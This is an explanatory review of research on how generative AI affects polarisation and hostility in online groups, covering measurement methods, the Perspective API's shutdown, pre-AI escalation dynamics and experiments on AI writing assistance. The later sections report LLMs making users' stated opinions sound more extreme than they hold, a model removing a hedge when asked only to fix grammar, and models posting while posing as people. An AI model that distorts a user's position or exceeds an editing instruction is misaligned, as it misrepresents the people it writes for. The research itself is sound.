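# Effects of generative AI on polarisation and hostility in online groups

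## What polarisation and hostility mean and how they are measured

Generative AI is software that produces text, images or sound on request. The main kind for text is the large language model (LLM), the type of system behind ChatGPT, which writes by predicting what is likely to come next. Since ChatGPT came out in November 2022, people have used LLMs to draft, complete and polish messages they send as their own, a practice known as AI writing assistance. LLMs also summarise discussion threads, reply in them or rank the posts.

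Generative AI tools arrived in political forums, comment sections and neighbourhood groups where people were already arguing. Researchers now study whether the tools push groups further apart and make the arguments nastier, or do the reverse. Their answers depend a good deal on what they measure, because "polarisation" covers several different things, and rude language is separate from all of them.

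### Positions, and who talks to whom

Ideological polarisation is the distance between the positions of opposing camps. The term fits best when the members of each camp also agree with one another, because two camps whose members are spread across the whole range of opinion overlap a great deal even when their average positions differ.

Researchers can measure the distance between two camps' positions directly with a survey. They ask people how strongly they support a policy, average the answers for each camp and subtract. No survey exists for millions of old forum comments, so researchers estimate positions from the text with a slant score. They take speeches by members of the US Congress, whose party is known, and find the phrases that one party uses more than the other. For example, Republicans prefer "death tax" and Democrats prefer "estate tax" for the same tax. Each phrase gets a weight,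 and the weights of the phrases in a comment give its score. *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse* (Wang, Anbudurai and colleagues, 2026) scores Reddit comments this way, from -1 (liberal) to 1 (conservative). The score is based on vocabulary, so a comment that quotes "death tax" to mock it still counts as leaning conservative.

A slant score measures the positions a group expresses, which can differ from the positions its members hold because many of them never post. Oswald, Schulz and Lorenz-Spreen (2025), in *Disentangling participation in online political discussions with a collective field experiment*, recruited 520 Americans into six private Reddit communities for four weeks. Of these, 331 wrote all 5,819 comments and the other 189 wrote nothing, even though two of the six communities paid people to comment. Earlier studies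 they review found that the most active posters hold more extreme opinions than the general population. Distance measured from posts will therefore tend to overstate the distance between people's views. AI writing assistance can also make expressed positions differ from held ones, since a model's draft may be firmer or milder than the view of the person who sends it.

Group polarisation is the tendency of like-minded people to end a discussion with a more extreme view than they began with. Unlike polarisation between groups, it can happen within a single group, and researchers detect it by asking that group's members for their views before and after they talk. When it happens in two opposed groups at once, their views also move further apart.

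An echo chamber is a setting in which people mostly meet views they already hold. One way to measure this is stance assortativity, the degree to which people are grouped with others who share their opinion. It equals (*s* − *e*) / (1 − *e*), where *s* is the share of replies between people who agree and *e* is the share that random mixing would produce. Suppose a forum splits evenly over a question and 80 of every 100 replies go to someone on the same side. Random mixing would give 50, so assortativity is (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.6. A value of 0 means opinion has no bearing on who answers whom, 1 means people answer only their own side, and −1, with an even split, means they answer only opponents. Experimenters can compute the same number for small discussion groups.

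### Feelings towards the other side

Affective polarisation is the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own side and towards the other side. It concerns emotion rather than policy views, so two people who nearly agree on tax can still think each other selfish or dangerous. The standard measure is the feeling thermometer, a survey scale from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm), with 50 for no particular feeling. The affective gap is a person's rating of their own side minus their rating of the other side.

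The American National Election Studies, an academic survey, has asked the question for decades. According to the University of Arizona's *Affective Polarization* page, Americans who identified with a party gave their own party an average rating of 70.7 in 1978 and 70.1 in 2024, while their average rating of the other party fell from 48.0 to 20.6. The gap grew from about 23 points to about 50, almost entirely because people rated the other party lower.

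Part of the recorded fall is probably due to a change in how the survey reaches people. Good Authority's *Americans' views of the opposite party have declined even further* (2025) explains that people give colder answers on a web form than to a live interviewer, by roughly 6 to 8 points. In interviews alone, the 2024 rating of the other party was 26. The article also warns against reading a low rating as hatred, since the question covers only warmth and favourability, and many respondents may be thinking of party leaders.

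The gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other can also shrink either because they warm to the other party or because they cool towards their own. Kim, Seckin and colleagues (2026), in *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*, had 1,983 US adults talk with a chatbot that posed as a Democrat or a Republican and either agreed or disagreed with them on an issue they had chosen. Compared with people whose chatbot was from their own party and agreed with them, those whose chatbot was from the other party and agreed with them ended with a smaller gap, mainly because they felt 4.3 points warmer towards the other party. People whose chatbot was from their own party and disagreed with them also ended with a smaller gap, but mainly because they felt 2.3 points cooler towards their own party. Both changes count as lower polarisation on this measure.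 For this reason, *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026) uses warmth towards the other party as its main outcome and reports the gap as a check.

Online groups often divide over an issue rather than a party. *The Ideological Turing Test for moderation of issue-based affective animosity* (2025) adapts the feeling thermometer to issues. Participants rate people who agree with a policy and people who disagree with it, and the lower of the two ratings is the measure.

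### Hostile words

Hostility here means insults, threats and contempt in what people write to or about others. It describes the text rather than the writer's feelings, since someone may loathe the other side and write nothing, or swear at a friend without ill will.

Most large studies measure hostility with a toxicity classifier, because people cannot rate millions of comments by hand. People read a sample of comments and mark the rude or abusive ones. A program then learns to predict those marks from the words and gives any new comment a toxicity score between 0 and 1, which is meant to estimate how likely readers are to find the comment rude or abusive. The best-known classifier is the Perspective API, an online service from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw, which researchers and newspapers have used since 2017.

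*Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026), a review of 241 papers that use or study the tool, notes that Jigsaw scaled its toxicity scores against a collection in which half the comments were toxic, which resembles no real forum. A score of 0.6 therefore does not mean that 60% of readers would object. Researchers also choose their own cut-offs. *Asymmetric Dynamics of Partisan Warriors in YouTube Comments* (2026), for instance, kept only comments that scored at least 0.578, the top tenth of its data. Scores are safest for comparing similar texts rated by the same version of the same classifier.

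### An invented example

Suppose a town forum argues about closing a street to cars. In the "before" month, members write their own comments, and in the "after" month, many of them ask an LLM to polish them. All the numbers below are invented.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Average position in posts, camp for closure (-1 to 1) | -0.2 | -0.5 |
| Average position in posts, camp against closure | 0.2 | 0.4 |
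| **Distance between expressed positions** | **0.4** | **0.9** |
| Distance between positions in a private survey (0 to 10 scale) | 4 | 4 |
| Warmth towards own camp minus warmth towards the other | 70 − 40 = 30 | 70 − 38 = 32 |
| Average toxicity score | 0.30 | 0.15 |

In the first month a typical comment reads "People who drive to the bakery are lazy idiots, but fine, keep Saturdays open." In the second it reads "The evidence leaves no reasonable case for allowing cars on this street at any time." The second comment drops both the insult and the concession. Expressed positions have moved apart and hostility has halved, but feelings have barely changed and people's private preferences for the street have not changed at all. Depending on the measure, one could accurately say that AI had polarised the forum or calmed it.

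Measures of polarisation and hostility also don't always change together in real data. Wang and colleagues report that positions on Reddit diverged and hostility fell after ChatGPT's release. In the chatbot experiment by Kim and colleagues, participants' feelings about the parties changed and they saw less distance between the parties, but their own positions did not change.

### What toxicity scores miss

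Sarcasm is the best-documented source of error in automated toxicity scores. In *From Toxicity in Online Comments to Incivility in American News*, Hede, Agarwal and colleagues (2021) had people rate the incivility of 219 snippets from three television news programmes on a ten-point scale. Human raters gave three sarcastic passages from MSNBC 7.5 or more, while Perspective scored them between 0.10 and 0.15. The errors changed the ranking of the programmes. People found PBS the most civil of the three, but Perspective rated it slightly less civil than MSNBC.

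Newer detectors still miss indirect hostility. In *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026), a study of online arguments about AI, the detector missed 24 of the 112 posts that human readers had marked toxic, and 10 of those 24 used sarcasm or mild derision. Polite contempt is even harder to detect. *ToxiFrench* (2025), a French test set for toxicity detection, has separate categories for hateful claims expressed courteously or benevolently and for neutral-looking remarks that convey condescension. *Mapping Election Toxicity on Social Media across Issue, Ideology, and Psychosocial Dimensions* (2026) cautions that even LLM-based detectors have difficulty distinguishing forms of political hostility and may misidentify who is attacking whom.

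Classifiers can also rate harmless text as hostile. According to Hartmann and colleagues, Perspective flags African-American English and reclaimed slurs too often. *Toxic Bias*, by Nogara, Pierri and colleagues, found that Perspective scores German as more toxic than other languages, and one abusive word that scored 0.97 in English scored 0.10 in Hindi. When an LLM rewrites a dialect comment in standard English, the score may therefore drop even if the comment was not hostile.

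These faults all tend to lower the scores of AI-polished text. In another invented example, "Only an idiot would fall for that" becomes "It is understandable that someone new to the subject would find that persuasive." A classifier that relies on insults will probably give the polished sentence a low score, though it may hurt its target just as much. Hartmann and colleagues describe how developers have used Perspective to remove toxic text from LLM training data and then to grade the finished models. Text from such a model scores low partly because its developers selected for low scores. Perspective also read only the first 501 characters of each comment, so it missed any hostility that came later.

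Polished text may also be friendlier. Finding out requires asking its readers, whose impressions can differ from the scores. Oswald and colleagues compared the average Perspective score of each of their six communities with how toxic its members felt it to be. The correlation was 0.15, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. With only six communities, all fairly civil, there was little variation to detect, but the result gives no reason to use a classifier in place of readers' judgments.

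### The end of the Perspective API

Google's tool is still running, but its last day of service will be 31 December 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Jigsaw stopped accepting new usage requests in February and offers no direct help with migration.

The shutdown makes an old problem with comparing Perspective scores over time permanent. Jigsaw retrained the model without version numbers, so the same text could get different scores in different years. Hartmann and colleagues report that when one team rescored a standard set of sentence openings with a later version, about 10,000 of them moved from toxic to non-toxic. An apparent fall in hostility over time could therefore be due to a change in the model. To preserve a fixed point of comparison, Hartmann and colleagues have published Perspective scores for 5.9 million snippets of text.

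Researchers have several substitutes for Jigsaw's tool. Detoxify is a free classifier that anyone can download and keep unchanged, but it was trained on Jigsaw's data and so uses Jigsaw's definition of toxicity. OpenAI offers a free moderation service, which it can change without notice, as Jigsaw did. Llama Guard and ShieldGemma are downloadable models that follow a written policy, so whoever writes the policy defines toxicity.

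Researchers can also give a general-purpose LLM a scoring guide and check its ratings against people's. Törnberg and Chueri (2025), in *Elite political incivility is rising across democracies*, had GPT-4.1 rate 13.8 million tweets by members of parliament from 0 (civil) to 3 (extremely uncivil). Four trained coders rated about 1,200 of the tweets without seeing the model's ratings. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, agreement between the model and the coders was 0.80, after weighting for how common each rating was, and agreement between the two main coders was 0.77. The coders had also flagged 84% of the tweets the model flagged as severe, but the model found only 65% of the severe tweets the coders flagged. This looks like the best current practice, mainly because the human ratings can be reused to test later models.

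### Where an LLM can enter a discussion

An LLM can affect an online argument at six points:

- before writing, when a person asks a chatbot about the issue and brings the answer to the thread;
- in the wording, when a person has a model draft, complete or polish a message;
- as a suggested reply, when the site or app offers a ready-made response to send or edit;
- as a participant, when a model posts in the thread itself, openly or posing as a person;
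- as a ranker of posts, when a model decides what each reader sees first and writes nothing;
- as a producer of hostile content, when someone uses a model to write abuse or propaganda.

The likely effects depend on where AI enters a discussion. A chatbot consulted beforehand may change what a person believes without any visible effect on what they write, while help with wording may change only the text. A ranking system can create an echo chamber, or open one up to other views, without changing any posts.

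Researchers use randomised experiments because people who use generative AI differ in other ways from people who do not, so simply comparing the two groups would mislead. In a randomised experiment, researchers decide by chance who gets the treatment, so any later difference between the groups that is too large to be luck must come from the treatment. To compare results from different scales, such as a feeling thermometer and a toxicity score, researchers often state them in standard deviations. A standard deviation is the typical distance of individual values from their average.

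## How online groups polarise and arguments turn hostile without AI

People quarrelled online for more than thirty years before ChatGPT came out. In *Persistent interaction patterns across social media platforms and over time*, Avalle, Di Marco and colleagues (2024) measured the toxicity of about 500 million comments from eight platforms. The oldest were posted in 1989 on Usenet, an early network of discussion groups. The study counted a comment as toxic if the Perspective classifier scored it above 0.6. Between 5% and 9% of Usenet comments were toxic, compared with 1% to 9% on Facebook, Reddit and Twitter, depending on the topic. The shares were higher on Gab and Voat, two sites with little moderation, and reached 19% on Voat. Some of what looks like an effect of generative AI may therefore be an older pattern continuing.

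### Why like-minded groups grow more extreme

Like-minded groups tend to become more extreme after discussion, a pattern that psychologists had recorded since the 1960s and that the legal scholar Cass Sunstein named the "law of group polarization" in 1999. In a 1969 study by Serge Moscovici and Marisa Zavalloni, French secondary-school students gave their opinions alone, discussed them in small groups until they agreed, and then gave them alone again. Students who began mildly in favour of General de Gaulle came to favour him more, and those who began mildly critical of Americans became more critical. A year later, David Myers and George Bishop grouped American high-school students by their level of racial prejudice and had each group discuss racial questions. Afterwards, the prejudiced groups were more prejudiced and the unprejudiced groups less so.

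Sunstein later tested the pattern on political issues with David Schkade and Reid Hastie. They brought together about sixty residents of two Colorado cities, liberal Boulder and conservative Colorado Springs, to discuss climate change, affirmative action and civil unions with people from their own city. Both sides became more extreme in their views, and members of each group agreed more with one another. The change also appeared in the answers people gave anonymously afterwards, so they were not just going along with the group in public.

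One cause of polarisation is that a like-minded group's pool of arguments mostly supports the side its members already lean towards. Suppose six neighbours all favour closing a street to cars. Each can think of three reasons for it and one against, but their reasons only partly overlap, so after talking they each know nine for and two against. Even someone who weighed every reason fairly would come away surer than before.

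Members also compare themselves with the group. A woman who thinks of herself as a firm supporter of the closure may find that everyone else is just as firm. She then takes a more extreme position to stay firmer than the rest, or just to avoid looking lukewarm, and others do the same.

Psychologists have tried to separate the effect of hearing arguments from the effect of learning where others stand. Eugene Burnstein and Amiram Vinokur arranged discussions in which members could not tell what positions the others held, and opinions shifted anyway. Other experimenters let people see one another's positions without any argument, and found smaller shifts. Daniel Isenberg reviewed the experiments in 1986 and concluded that both shift opinions, and that arguments usually have the larger effect.

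An online forum probably strengthens both, because its most active posters tend to be its more extreme members. They supply most of the arguments, and a newcomer who reads the thread to learn where the group stands will overestimate how extreme it is. Sunstein also described how the shift can weaken or reverse when a group contains two opposed camps of similar size and a balanced stock of arguments. Its members then often move closer together.

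### The dispute over echo chambers

Group polarisation needs a like-minded group, so it matters whether people online mostly meet their own side. A 2021 study by Matteo Cinelli and colleagues compared more than 100 million pieces of content from Facebook, Twitter, Reddit and Gab on subjects such as vaccination and gun control. Users on Facebook and Twitter clustered strongly with people who shared their leaning, while Reddit was less segregated than Facebook. Another 2021 study, by Gianmarco De Francisci Morales and colleagues, examined Reddit's main politics forum during the 2016 US election. Supporters of Donald Trump and Hillary Clinton replied to each other more often than expected by chance, so stance assortativity was below zero, the reverse of an echo chamber.

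Researchers disagree partly because they count different things. Studies that count shares or follows tend to find echo chambers, while those that count replies may find hostile arguments between the two sides. In 2011, Michael Conover and colleagues analysed some 250,000 political tweets from the weeks before the 2010 US midterm elections. The network of retweets split into a left camp and a right camp with few links between them, but the network of mentions, where users address one another by name, did not. People retweeted their own side and argued with the other.

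Contact with the other side does not always reduce polarisation, which suggests that isolation is not the main cause. In a 2018 study of Democrats and Republicans who used Twitter at least three times a week, Christopher Bail and colleagues paid a randomly chosen part of the sample to follow an automated account for a month. The account retweeted 24 messages a day from politicians, media outlets and campaign groups on the opposing side. Republicans who followed the liberal account became substantially more conservative. Democrats who followed the conservative account moved slightly to the left, but that change could have been due to chance.

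That result shows that exposure can backfire, but it covers only one sort of exposure, in which participants read broadcasts by prominent partisans and did not talk with anybody. In a Facebook experiment that Ro'ee Levy published in 2021, people invited to follow news outlets from the other side ended up with less negative feelings towards the opposing party, but their political opinions did not change.

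Petter Törnberg argued in 2022 that online interaction polarises people by connecting them with others outside their local area, rather than by isolating them, as the echo chamber theory holds. In a town, people may disagree with a neighbour about taxes but share a church and support the same football team. Because these divisions cut across one another, no neighbour is an opponent in everything. Online, people deal with strangers from far outside their town and adopt the positions and tastes of those on their own political side. Local differences fade and the divisions line up, until the two camps differ in religion, diet and humour as well as in how they vote. Törnberg calls this sorting. It can raise affective polarisation even if nobody's view on any policy becomes more extreme, because opponents now seem alien in every respect. He demonstrated the process in a computer simulation, which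 shows that it could happen but not how much of the real rise in dislike it explains.

Some of the comment data fit his emphasis on conflict. For part of their collection, Avalle and colleagues inferred users' political leaning from the news outlets they liked, then measured the spread of leanings in each thread. Longer threads had a wider spread, and toxicity rose with it. The study did not vary the audience, so it could not rule out that heated subjects attract both mixed audiences and hostile comments.

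The two accounts are compatible, because a person can learn arguments in a friendly community and form an impression of opponents from fights elsewhere. On this reading, discussion with like-minded people mostly changes people's positions, while hostile contact mostly changes how they feel about the other side.

### How a thread turns hostile

The best experiment on this is in *Anyone Can Become a Troll* (Cheng, Bernstein and colleagues, 2017). It had 667 paid participants take a short quiz and then comment on an article that urged women to vote for Hillary Clinton. Half got an easy quiz, and half got one so hard that they answered about two of its fifteen questions and were then told they had done worse than average. Separately, half saw three harmless comments already under the article, and half saw three nasty ones. Two judges then marked each new comment as trolling or not, without knowing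 which group it came from.

Among participants who took an easy quiz and saw harmless comments, 35% of new comments were trolling. A bad mood alone or nasty comments alone raised the share to just under half, and both together raised it to 68%. Even 35% is high, because the judges counted sarcasm and off-topic remarks as well as abuse, and because every participant had to post something. The comparison between groups is still sound, and it shows that ordinary people become nastier when irritated and when others have been nasty first.

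The same team examined 16.5 million comments on CNN's website, using users' reports of abuse as the sign of trolling. They excluded users the site had banned. When none of the first four posts in an exchange had been reported, a newcomer's fifth post had a 2% chance of being reported. The chance was 7% after one reported post and 49% after four. Because some subjects attract abuse from everybody, the team also compared exchanges under the same article. In exchanges that opened with a reported post, 9.6% of later posts were reported, compared with 5.9% in the others.

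Online conversations that turn hostile often show signs of it in their wording while they are still civil. *Conversations Gone Awry* (Zhang, Chang and colleagues, 2018) examined 1,270 conversations between Wikipedia editors that began civilly, half of which ended in a personal attack by one of the first two speakers. The researchers paired each of these with a conversation from the same discussion page that stayed civil, to control for topic. Conversations that later went wrong more often began with a direct question ("Why's there no mention of it?") or a sentence starting with "you". Those that stayed civil more often began with a greeting, thanks or a hedge such as "it seems".

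These signs predict later attacks only weakly. Given only the first comment and its reply from each of two conversations, a program that used such cues picked the one that later turned hostile 61.6% of the time, and 64.9% with toxicity scores added. People managed 72%, and guessing would give 50%. The person who was later attacked often contributed too, answering a sharp opening with a "you" of their own. Zhang and colleagues stress that the link is a correlation. An editor who is already annoyed may both write bluntly and attack later, so softening the opening might change the wording without removing the annoyance.

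In the larger data, long threads are generally more toxic than short ones from the start, and they do not get steadily worse as they go on. Avalle and colleagues found that long threads contain a higher share of toxic comments than short ones on nearly every platform. When they cut each long thread into equal slices, the average share stayed about level from beginning to end. A hostile opening can still matter a great deal, as on CNN's site, because a thread tends to keep the tone it begins with.

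As discussions went on, the number of people taking part fell at almost the same rate in toxic and non-toxic threads, so toxicity did not drive commenters away. These data don't include people who read a thread, disliked it and never commented.

### Who writes the hostile comments

Kumar, Hancock and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Behaviors of Toxic Accounts on Reddit*, found that although only 3.1% of accounts wrote a toxic comment over eighteen months, 55% posted in a thread that contained one. They used a very strict threshold for toxicity, a score above 0.9 on Perspective's severe toxicity scale.

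The team then sorted the roughly half of these accounts that had enough history to classify. Occasional offenders made up 72% of them and wrote about 70% of the toxic comments, while serial abusers made up 4.3% and wrote 3.1%. "Occasional" refers to the share of an account's comments that were toxic. A typical account in this group wrote 521 comments, of which about a dozen (2.4%) were toxic. Toxic accounts as a whole wrote a third of all comments on Reddit, so banning them would remove much of the site's discussion.

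The 3.1% figure depends heavily on the cut-off. Lee, Neumann and colleagues (2025), in *Americans overestimate how many social media users post harmful content*, reanalysed the same data and found that the share rises to 13.9% with a threshold of 0.8 and 33.1% with a threshold of 0.5. Americans in the study guessed that more than 40% of Reddit accounts had posted severely toxic comments, even though they were good at telling which comments the classifier would mark and were nearly right about how much of the site's content these accounts produce. People seem to judge the amount of abuse correctly but attribute it to far too many accounts.

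Commenters' character clearly contributes to their hostility, but their surroundings appear to determine when they act on it. Cheng and colleagues tried to predict which CNN comments users would report. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, predictions based on the preceding posts in the discussion scored 0.74, and those based on the commenter's own record scored 0.66. Kumar and colleagues found that a typical toxic account was active in 27 communities and toxic in only 13% of them. However, PsyPost's *Politically engaged redditors tend to be more toxic* reports an analysis of 6.3 million Reddit users in which people who took part in partisan communities were also more toxic in nonpolitical ones.

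### Why negativity feeds itself

Threads can also turn negative when nobody is angry. In their 2026 paper *Differentiation drives the erosion of positivity on social media*, Mao, Leong and colleagues attribute this to the wish to add something new. They analysed 2.05 billion comments from 2,150 Reddit communities and found that comments grew more negative as threads went on and as communities aged. As comments grew more negative, they also became less like what others had already written. The shift towards negativity was strongest in conversations that had started positive.

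Joshua Conrad Jackson, a co-author, explained the idea to Boles (2026) in *Does vitriol make you feel special?*: "Negative information is just much more diverse than positive information." Once the top comment on a film is "I liked it", there is little to add except a complaint. Larger communities drifted further towards negativity, as one would expect if more of the obvious remarks had already been made.

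An experiment with 3,685 people supports this. Participants in a simulated discussion grew more negative over time only when the researchers rewarded them for being unique, and the effect was stronger when the discussion had begun positively.

This finding may not conflict with the level toxicity that Avalle and colleagues saw within threads, because the measures differ. A thread can become more critical without becoming more abusive. For example, "The second half drags" is a negative comment, but a toxicity classifier would not flag it. The distinction also matters for friendly openings, which were associated with fewer personal attacks on Wikipedia but a steeper increase in complaints on Reddit.

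### The escalation loop

Together, these findings describe a loop. No study has followed the whole loop, and the evidence for its steps comes from different sites and years, so the order is partly an inference. Changes in the wording of messages, their volume, their audience or what people see could speed up or slow down the loop at each step.

1. Someone posts a pointed message, perhaps after a bad day. Wording matters most here. A hedge or a greeting might slow things, provided that the words themselves do some of the damage and are not only a sign of the writer's mood.

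2. The target answers. In the Reddit data, this happened in nearly half of the links between a toxic commenter and a target, and most toxic accounts that took part in such exchanges had been on the receiving end as well. A milder answer could end the matter, and Zhang and colleagues noticed conversations that recovered because someone stayed calm or made amends. Volume matters too, because anything that makes a retort quicker to write will tend to produce more retorts.

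3. Onlookers take the exchange as the local standard. Visibility governs this step. On CNN's site, a reported post did more harm when it stood directly above the next commenter than when it stood three places higher, so moving hostile comments out of sight should help. *From toxicity to conformity*, a 2026 study of Telegram, likewise treats toxicity as a norm to which a community's members adapt.

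4. A crowd arrives. Avalle and colleagues found that the share of toxic comments was higher during a thread's busiest spell than just before it, and in most cases it stayed somewhat raised afterwards. Both volume and audience are at work, since a busy thread brings in people from opposing camps. A smaller or slower discussion might cool, though one closed to opponents would risk the drift towards extremes that like-minded groups show.

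5. Some people fall silent and others post more. In the four-week Reddit experiment by Oswald and colleagues, members who never wrote were more likely to see the discussions as toxic. Among those who did write, the ones who saw toxicity wrote the most. The people who remain audible are therefore those whom hostility provokes. Paying members $2 for each day on which they commented evened out participation, whereas reminders to stay civil changed neither who took part nor how toxic the comments were.

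6. Approval and sharing reward some messages over others, which is again a matter of visibility. Oswald and colleagues saw that people whose comments had won upvotes wrote more the next day. Rathje, Van Bavel and van der Linden (2021), in *Out-group animosity drives engagement on social media*, studied 2.7 million Facebook and Twitter posts by news outlets and members of the US Congress. Each word that referred to the opposing side raised the odds of a share by 67%. Plain rudeness earns no such bonus, as toxic comments in the data of Avalle and colleagues did not collect more likes. Disapproval may even help. According to Dolan (2026), in *What happens when people get downvoted on Reddit?*, users who received downvotes posted more but in a softer tone, although earlier research that Cheng and colleagues cite had found that downvoted users went on to write worse posts. Experiments that change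 feeds test this step directly.

7. People carry the quarrel into the next discussion. CNN commenters with a clean record who had one post reported were about twice as likely as similar users to have their next post, in a different discussion, reported too (4.6% against 2.1%). They may also carry away a darker view of other people. When Lee and colleagues told participants how few accounts post severe abuse, those participants felt better and saw less moral decline in their fellow citizens, though their general trust in others did not change. From here the loop returns to the first step. Time slows it, since the risk of a second reported post was highest within five minutes of the first and fell as the gap grew. A person who can write more posts in less time has less of that gap.

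## What AI writing assistance does to the tone and position of a message

Several years before ChatGPT, Gmail offered "smart replies", short ready-made answers that a user could tap to send. By 2017 these made up 12% of all messages sent through the service. They are the simplest form of AI writing assistance, and early experiments on them found mostly positive effects.

Hohenstein, Kizilcec and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence in communication impacts language and social relationships*, had 219 pairs of online workers chat about how their job marketplace should handle unfairly rejected work. Each person was randomly assigned to see Google's suggested replies or not, and nobody knew whether their partner had them. The suggestions made up 14.3% of messages. The more a person used them, the closer and more cooperative that person seemed to their partner, and the more positive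 the partner's own typed messages became.

Suspicion of AI use had the opposite effect. Participants who believed their partner was using its suggestions rated the partner as less cooperative and more dominant, whether or not they were right. Their guesses correlated only weakly with actual use (0.22).

A second experiment, with 291 pairs, varied which replies the app suggested. Chats became more negative when it offered replies such as "No you are not" than when it offered friendly ones. The difference nearly disappeared when the researchers excluded the suggested messages, so it came almost entirely from the inserted text. The people in these pairs shared a grievance and did not belong to opposing camps. Smart replies also express little opinion, whereas an LLM can write the argument as well as the pleasantries.

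### The same opinions with and without AI

Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, asked 1,501 UK adults to write political paragraphs. The sample matched the census on age, gender and race. Each person received three random statements from a set of 100 balanced between left and right. For each one, they rated their agreement from 0 to 100, listed at least two reasons and wrote a paragraph of at least 100 words.

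Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT then wrote another paragraph from one of those three inputs. The writer could edit it until it reflected their opinion, and then chose which of the two paragraphs they would rather use to explain their view to somebody.

People edited only 23% of the AI paragraphs, usually lightly, and preferred the AI version to their own in 63% of cases. Convenience can't explain that preference, because they had already written their own paragraphs. In just over half of the cases where they preferred the AI version, they said it expressed their opinion better.

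A separate group of 10,017 UK adults rated the paragraphs on 29 attributes, with no mention of AI. The main analysis left out the 16% of cases in which the writer preferred their own version, since few people would post a draft they liked less. The table gives the average difference between the AI-assisted paragraphs and the ones the same people wrote alone, for some of the attributes rated from 0 to 100.

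| Readers' impression | Change with AI |
|---|---|
| Extremity of the writer's political opinion | +4.5 |
| Writer's confidence | +7.8 |
| Writer's openness to changing their mind | −0.8 |
| Writer's friendliness | +4.5 |
| Writer's optimism | +9.6 |
| Anger | −3.7 |
| Disgust | −3.5 |
| Fear | −0.7 |
| Clarity of the paragraph | +9.5 |
| Informativeness of the paragraph | +23.4 |

Writers who used AI seemed more certain and extreme to readers, but also calmer and kinder. The political and emotional changes were modest compared with the gain in informativeness, but they came from ordinary requests to write or improve a text. Some purpose-built tools instruct the model to soften messages, but these requests did not.

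AI assistance made readers' impressions of the writers less accurate, judged against the writers' answers to the same questions about themselves. This weakens the objection that the AI paragraphs were more accurate because they brought out convictions the writers had expressed clumsily, though the writers' preference for those paragraphs lends it some support. Writers did not welcome the change either. On a scale from 0 to 100, they rated the prospect of AI making them sound clearer at 81 and the prospect of AI making their politics seem more extreme at 35. They accepted the paragraphs either without noticing that the position had moved or without minding enough to reject them.

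### Where the extra firmness comes from

The less a writer supplied, the more the AI changed readers' impressions. On a 0-100 scale, the average shift across the twenty attributes was 10.5 points when the model received only the agreement rating and 10.2 when it received the bullet points. The shift fell to 6.0 when the model was asked to "improve" the writer's full paragraph and 4.8 when it was asked to "rewrite" it. A forum member who pastes in a finished comment will therefore still be misread, but less than one who types two reasons and asks for a post.

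The choice of assistant made almost no difference. The average shifts were 8.8 points for Claude, 8.7 for DeepSeek and 8.6 for ChatGPT, and no two models moved any attribute significantly in opposite directions. Röttger and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that the common cause is training on human ratings, because raters may favour text that sounds informed, confident and upbeat.

The three assistants date from 2024 and 2025, but newer models also turn moderate opinions into strong ones. *Stance Drift* (Liu, Bien and colleagues, 2026) gave nine models a debating proposition and one of five positions, from "agree strongly" to "disagree strongly", and asked for a short argument. A fresh copy of the same model then read the argument and reported its position. All nine models turned moderate positions into strong ones more often than the reverse. GPT-5.4, the newest OpenAI model tested,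 turned about 82% of moderate positions into strong ones on the same side, but only about 0.5% of strong positions into moderate ones.

Part of that drift arose when the model interpreted the arguments. The team had nine people label 100 of GPT-5.4's arguments on the proposition that people should abandon AI. They rated the arguments meant to disagree mildly as mild disagreement, but GPT-5.4 rated them as strong disagreement. They also found that all twenty arguments meant to agree mildly actually disagreed. One proposition is too few to generalise from, but the result suggests that a thread could drift twice if some members draft with an LLM and others use one to summarise those messages.

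AI assistance can instead leave a text with no position. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) asked 100 Americans to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness, and gave 55 of them a chatbot to use as they liked. Among the 27 who let it write much of the essay, the share of neutral essays was 69% higher than among people without a chatbot. Participants chose how much to use the chatbot, so the heavy users may have cared less about the question to begin with.

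In the British experiment, every model received the writer's position, whereas writers in the essay experiment could give the model just the question. A model probably strengthens a position it is given and tends to survey the arguments when it has none. People who post in political threads usually have a position, so the British result is the better guide to online groups.

Even a request to correct the grammar can change how firm a text sounds. Abdulhai and colleagues gave three models 86 student essays from 2021 on self-driving cars. When told to fix only the grammar, Claude Haiku removed the "perhaps" from one student's statement that "perhaps America is not ready for self-driving cars". Such hedges may matter in an argument, since Zhang and colleagues found them more often in Wikipedia conversations that stayed civil.

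When asked for a general revision instead, the three models raised the density of positive words by 37% to 54% and of negative words by 24% to 38%. The rise in negative words is compatible with the calmer impression that British readers had, because a word list counts "fatal" as negative wherever it occurs, while the readers were judging how angry the writer was.

### Writers who sound more alike

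AI assistance shifted the average and also narrowed the differences between writers. Readers in the British experiment rated the AI-assisted paragraphs as more similar to one another than the unaided ones on 22 of the 29 attributes. For confidence, the standard deviation fell from 24.1 to 20.5 points.

Most of the narrowing came from the bottom of the scale. The tenth of writers whose own paragraphs sounded least confident gained 18.3 points from AI, while the tenth who sounded most confident gained 2.6. Some of that difference is probably chance, because a paragraph that happened to get harsh raters will look better in any second version. This problem doesn't affect the fall in the overall spread.

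Research on the texts themselves has found similar effects. According to *How Did Writing Change At CHI* (2026), Padmakumar and He found that argumentative essays by different people became less diverse when the writers used a model. Sourati and colleagues studied 880,000 texts and found that the style became more uniform and less complex while the core content stayed the same. *Voice Under Revision* (2026) calls this effect "register leveling", meaning that differences between styles and genres blur.

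The common style leans Western. In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2025) had 118 people from India and the United States write short pieces about topics such as a favourite food or festival, some with suggestions from GPT-4o as they typed. With the suggestions, the Indian participants wrote more like the Americans, even when describing their own festivals. British readers similarly took AI-assisted writers for more privileged people. The odds that they guessed a higher level were 5.3 times as great for education and 4.4 times for income.

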